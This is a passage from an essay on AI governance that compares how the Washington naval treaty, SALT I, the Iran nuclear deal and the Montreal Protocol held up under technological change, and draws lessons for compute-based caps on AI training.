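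Japan had accepted 60% of the American battleship tonnage in return for the freeze on bases, because an American fleet would be weaker so far from home. Longer-range ships made the freeze less valuable. Every party was free to improve its designs, but this erosion hurt Japan more than the United States.

The parties tightened the treaty once, in London in 1930. They agreed not to start any of the replacement battleships that the original timetable allowed between 1931 and 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The United States and Britain each gave up the right to start ten ships. The London treaty also extended limits to cruisers and submarines, which caused a political fight in Tokyo. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he died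 the following year. The treaty's opponents then gradually forced its supporters out of influential positions in the Japanese navy.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, saying it wanted to abolish fixed ratios (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), answered in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. Under the treaty, one country's notice was enough to end the limits for all five signatories at the end of 1936.

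Neither statement mentions new technology. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the collapse to changes in politics and economics. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its admirals had come to see parity as a matter of status as well as safety. Governments that had cut naval spending in the 1920s to help their economies now increased it for the same reason. American and British leaders also believed they would win a shipbuilding race. The longer range of American ships may have strengthened the Japanese admirals' case, but Japanese opponents of the treaty had demanded a better ratio since 1922, before most of those improvements were made.

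A second attempt to tighten the limits failed. The 1936 London treaty lowered the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington signatories had not accepted the change by April 1937 (treaty copy, National Library of New Zealand). Japan refused (*Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*, Office of the Historian). Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its next class of battleships, while the United States was able to switch to 16. A country that prepares early for a stricter limit can therefore end up worse off if others don't follow.

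### Missiles, 1972–1977

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements. One restricted defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could have 1,054 land-based launchers and up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have 1,618 land-based launchers and up to 950 tubes.

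Launchers were easy to count because satellites could see them. The text in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement* relies on each side's own means of verification, chiefly satellites, and explicitly allows both sides to modernise their missiles. A silo could grow by only 10–15%, but there was no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry.

Engineers had already found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let both countries add warheads without adding launchers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. If the rest carried one, the same 1,054 launchers would hold about 2,100 warheads. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says the two countries together added 12,000 warheads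 over the following decade.

This is the clearest case of a limit that both sides obeyed while it lost much of its purpose. The negotiators knew about MIRVs when they left them outside the limit. FAS's *SALT 1* notes that the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and was already putting MIRVs on its missiles during the talks. *SALT Treaties* puts the American lead in this technology at five years. The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because its missiles were more accurate and could carry more warheads, so it had little reason to give up MIRVs.

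The advantage didn't last. *SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes American fears that the Soviet Union would combine MIRVs and better guidance with its larger missiles. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. But if each missile carries six accurate warheads and the attacker aims two at every silo, one missile can destroy three. Whoever strikes first then gains an advantage, which arms control was supposed to prevent.

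The OSD Historical Office concludes that SALT made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs unlimited. That judgment depends on what the two countries would have built without any agreement, which nobody can observe. American officials disagreed about the danger at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful strike on America's land-based missiles would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and analysts at the National Security Council pointed out that missiles on submarines would survive to retaliate. The number of warheads grew enormously, but the effect of that growth on the risk of war is much less certain.

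Officials also disagreed about what to limit next. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, wanted rough equality in throw weight, the load a missile can carry, because a bigger missile could hold more or larger warheads. Others in the Pentagon replied that accuracy mattered most, since an accurate warhead can be small and doesn't need a big missile. An AI cap written in FLOP likewise limits one quantity when another may matter more.

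The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and both countries said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a replacement. SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to close the gap by limiting missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type. Satellites couldn't show whether a particular missile carried MIRVs, so the two sides agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with them, every launcher for that type would count as having them. An AI agreement could use a similar rule where direct measurement is impossible, for instance by treating every cluster capable of a banned training run as if it were being used for one.

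Technology had created the need for a stricter treaty, SALT II. EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties* describes how SALT II ran into political trouble after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which did much to prevent its ratification. The Senate never approved the treaty, although both countries broadly followed its limits for several years.

### Uranium, 2015–2018

The nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest precedent for setting an AI cap by breakout time. In that agreement, breakout time meant how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, excluding the time to turn it into a working weapon. Before the agreement, American officials estimated this at two to three months. The agreement's target was one year, which was meant to hold for at least ten years.

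Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The agreement let Iran keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas form, which represented about 1,000 of those units and left 4,000 to do. It also allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Each did about 0.8 units a year, so together they would need about a year to do the remaining work.

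This arithmetic is simplified, but it shows why limiting the number of centrifuges wasn't enough. If each machine did six times as much work, the same number of machines would need only two months. Iran was developing machines about that capable, so the agreement also restricted research. For the first eight and a half years, Iran could test its most advanced designs only as single machines or in small groups. Limits on the uranium stock and enrichment level would last 15 years, longer than the ten-year limit on the number of centrifuges.

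Officials expected breakout time to fall as these limits expired. In April 2015, Barack Obama told NPR that by years 13 to 15 it might have shrunk "almost down to zero". A State Department spokeswoman said the next day that he had been describing a world without an agreement. But he also said in the interview that breakout times could be much shorter in those years. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained an Iranian plan to start replacing old centrifuges with several thousand advanced ones in about 2027. The agency reported that breakout time could then drop to six months or less.

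None of that had happened when Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and breakout time was still about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, after the United States restored sanctions. It accumulated more uranium, enriched some of it to 60% and installed advanced centrifuges. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025.

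Better centrifuges therefore didn't cause the collapse directly. The timetable did affect the politics, because Trump called the expiry dates unacceptable and said Iran could soon be close to a bomb even if it complied. He also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and he had campaigned against the agreement, so he might have left even if the limits had been permanent. Still, critics used a weakness ten years away to attack an agreement that was working at the time. An AI cap that visibly weakens each year might face the same attack much sooner.

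The aftermath also supports Barnett's concern about knowledge that governments can't take back. During talks to revive the agreement in early 2022, American officials reportedly concluded that its original limits would no longer ensure a one-year breakout time. Iran could dismantle its new centrifuges and ship its uranium abroad, but its engineers had learned to build and run better machines. The same year of warning would have required stricter limits than in 2015.

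### Ozone, 1987 to the present

The best precedent for repeated tightening is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 environmental treaty. It covered chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required countries to cut CFC production and use by half by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to the start of 1996.

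The parties could make these changes without a new treaty because the protocol lets them adjust the schedule for any chemical it already covers. It also requires a review at least every four years, based on assessments by expert panels. The parties first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change takes effect about six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties made six rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2007.

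| Agreement | How the parties could tighten it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Everyone had to agree | Building halt extended in 1930, smaller guns blocked by Japan in 1937 |
| SALT I | New agreement | SALT II signed in 1979 but not ratified |
| Iran deal | New agreement | No tightening, and limits due to expire on fixed dates |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds vote for chemicals already covered | Six rounds of adjustments by 2007 |

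The quick procedure can't add a new group of chemicals. For that, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They used this slower route in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An AI agreement built the same way could lower its FLOP threshold quickly, but adding a new kind of rule, such as a chip limit or a research ban, would require another round of ratification.

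Voting rules also can't explain all of the protocol's success. Chemical companies developed substitutes, which made each cut cheaper to accept, and developing countries got extra time to comply and money from a special fund. Better AI methods, by contrast, make a cap harder to accept. The comparison would be closer if research produced safer systems that did most of what people wanted from the forbidden ones.

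A two-thirds vote is also less useful when two powers matter far more than the others. A hundred countries could outvote the United States or China on an AI cap, but either could then leave, and the agreement would probably collapse. The veto in the 2025 MIRI draft addresses this problem.

The protocol has also had a serious secret breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The protocol survived this years-long breach because the extra chemicals delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. If a secret AI project needed only a few months, discovering it six years later would be too late to stop it.

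### Looking for a rebound

These treaties are mostly evidence about whether limits hold, while the pause-overhang argument concerns what happens after limits end. Jeffrey Heninger looked for evidence of that in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, searching for technologies in which an outside event stopped progress, the inputs kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of technological records.

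The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Records then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Fibre-optic cables improved in a burst after a pause, but nobody had stopped engineers from working on them. The pause happened because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. Heninger had no good data on production costs, so the drop in drinking is weak evidence of whether brewing had become cheaper.

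He gives several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments after about a year but replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that looks blocked, and the workers take longer to return. Makers of an important input may improve it more slowly once they lose a major customer. He concludes that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

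Heninger later looked at navies, after a reader suggested the Washington treaty. Data on total tonnage seemed to show a rebound after the interwar years for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. American tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. But a specialist in naval history persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, partly because they mixed warships with support vessels. Heninger also thought that a navy's size depended mainly on the international situation. The United States was fighting a world war and would have built many ships with or without an earlier treaty.

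The best evidence of an overhang from that period is the quality of aircraft, which improved greatly while the treaties limited the ships that carried them. As a result, the carriers of the 1940s were far more dangerous than the same tonnage would have been in 1922. But the parties had been free to improve their aircraft all along, so little of this progress was delayed until the treaties ended.

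The main objection to applying Heninger's survey to AI, raised in a comment on AI Impacts, is that the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is building frontier models. For many other technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause.

Heninger's point about losing a major customer applies to chipmakers too. It is a good reason to expect a smaller overhang, but there would still be one, since the stock of AI chips would keep growing even if spending on them fell by half. The land speed record also fits the objection quite well. Air forces and airlines paid for better jet engines for reasons unrelated to racing cars, and the record was the only case in which the survey found a rebound after outside interference. One example can't establish a rule, but the survey contains few other technologies whose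 main input improved so independently during a pause.

A search for rebounds also can't show how strong a secret violator would have become during the pause. The graphs record public achievements and market prices, so they would miss a covert programme unless it revealed itself.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cases show that technology normally improves under a fixed limit and that negotiators usually see it coming. A limit can weaken for years without collapsing, and parties can sometimes tighten it. The cases can't show how often AI caps would fail, because four well-known treaties are too few and aren't a random sample. Governments may also have avoided signing agreements in fields where technology was changing fastest.

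The biggest difference between these treaties and AI caps is the speed of improvement. MIRVs roughly doubled the number of warheads on America's land-based missiles in about five years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the same FLOP limit permits almost 7,800 times as much effective compute after five years. Even if it falls only threefold a year, the limit permits 243 times as much. A review every four or eight years, as in the Montreal and Washington treaties, would come much too late.

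Breaking out of the naval limits also took years, whereas a country that used existing data centres to break an AI cap might need only months. Japan began building the battleship Yamato in 1937, the year after the Washington limits ended, and completed it in December 1941. It was nearly twice the permitted size, with guns of about 18 inches. Japan's rivals had seven years between its notice of withdrawal and the arrival of this first such ship, and the United States had started a large building programme even before the notice.

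None of the four agreements ended because a party secretly overtook the others, which is the outcome Gan's model is about. A different treaty, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, comes closer. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used genetic engineering, which was only just being invented when the ban was agreed. Western governments had suspicions, but they got detailed evidence only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and the ban remained in force throughout. The ban had no inspectors, so an AI agreement with good monitoring should do better. But the Soviet case shows that a research programme that needs few large facilities can stay hidden for more than a decade while its methods improve.
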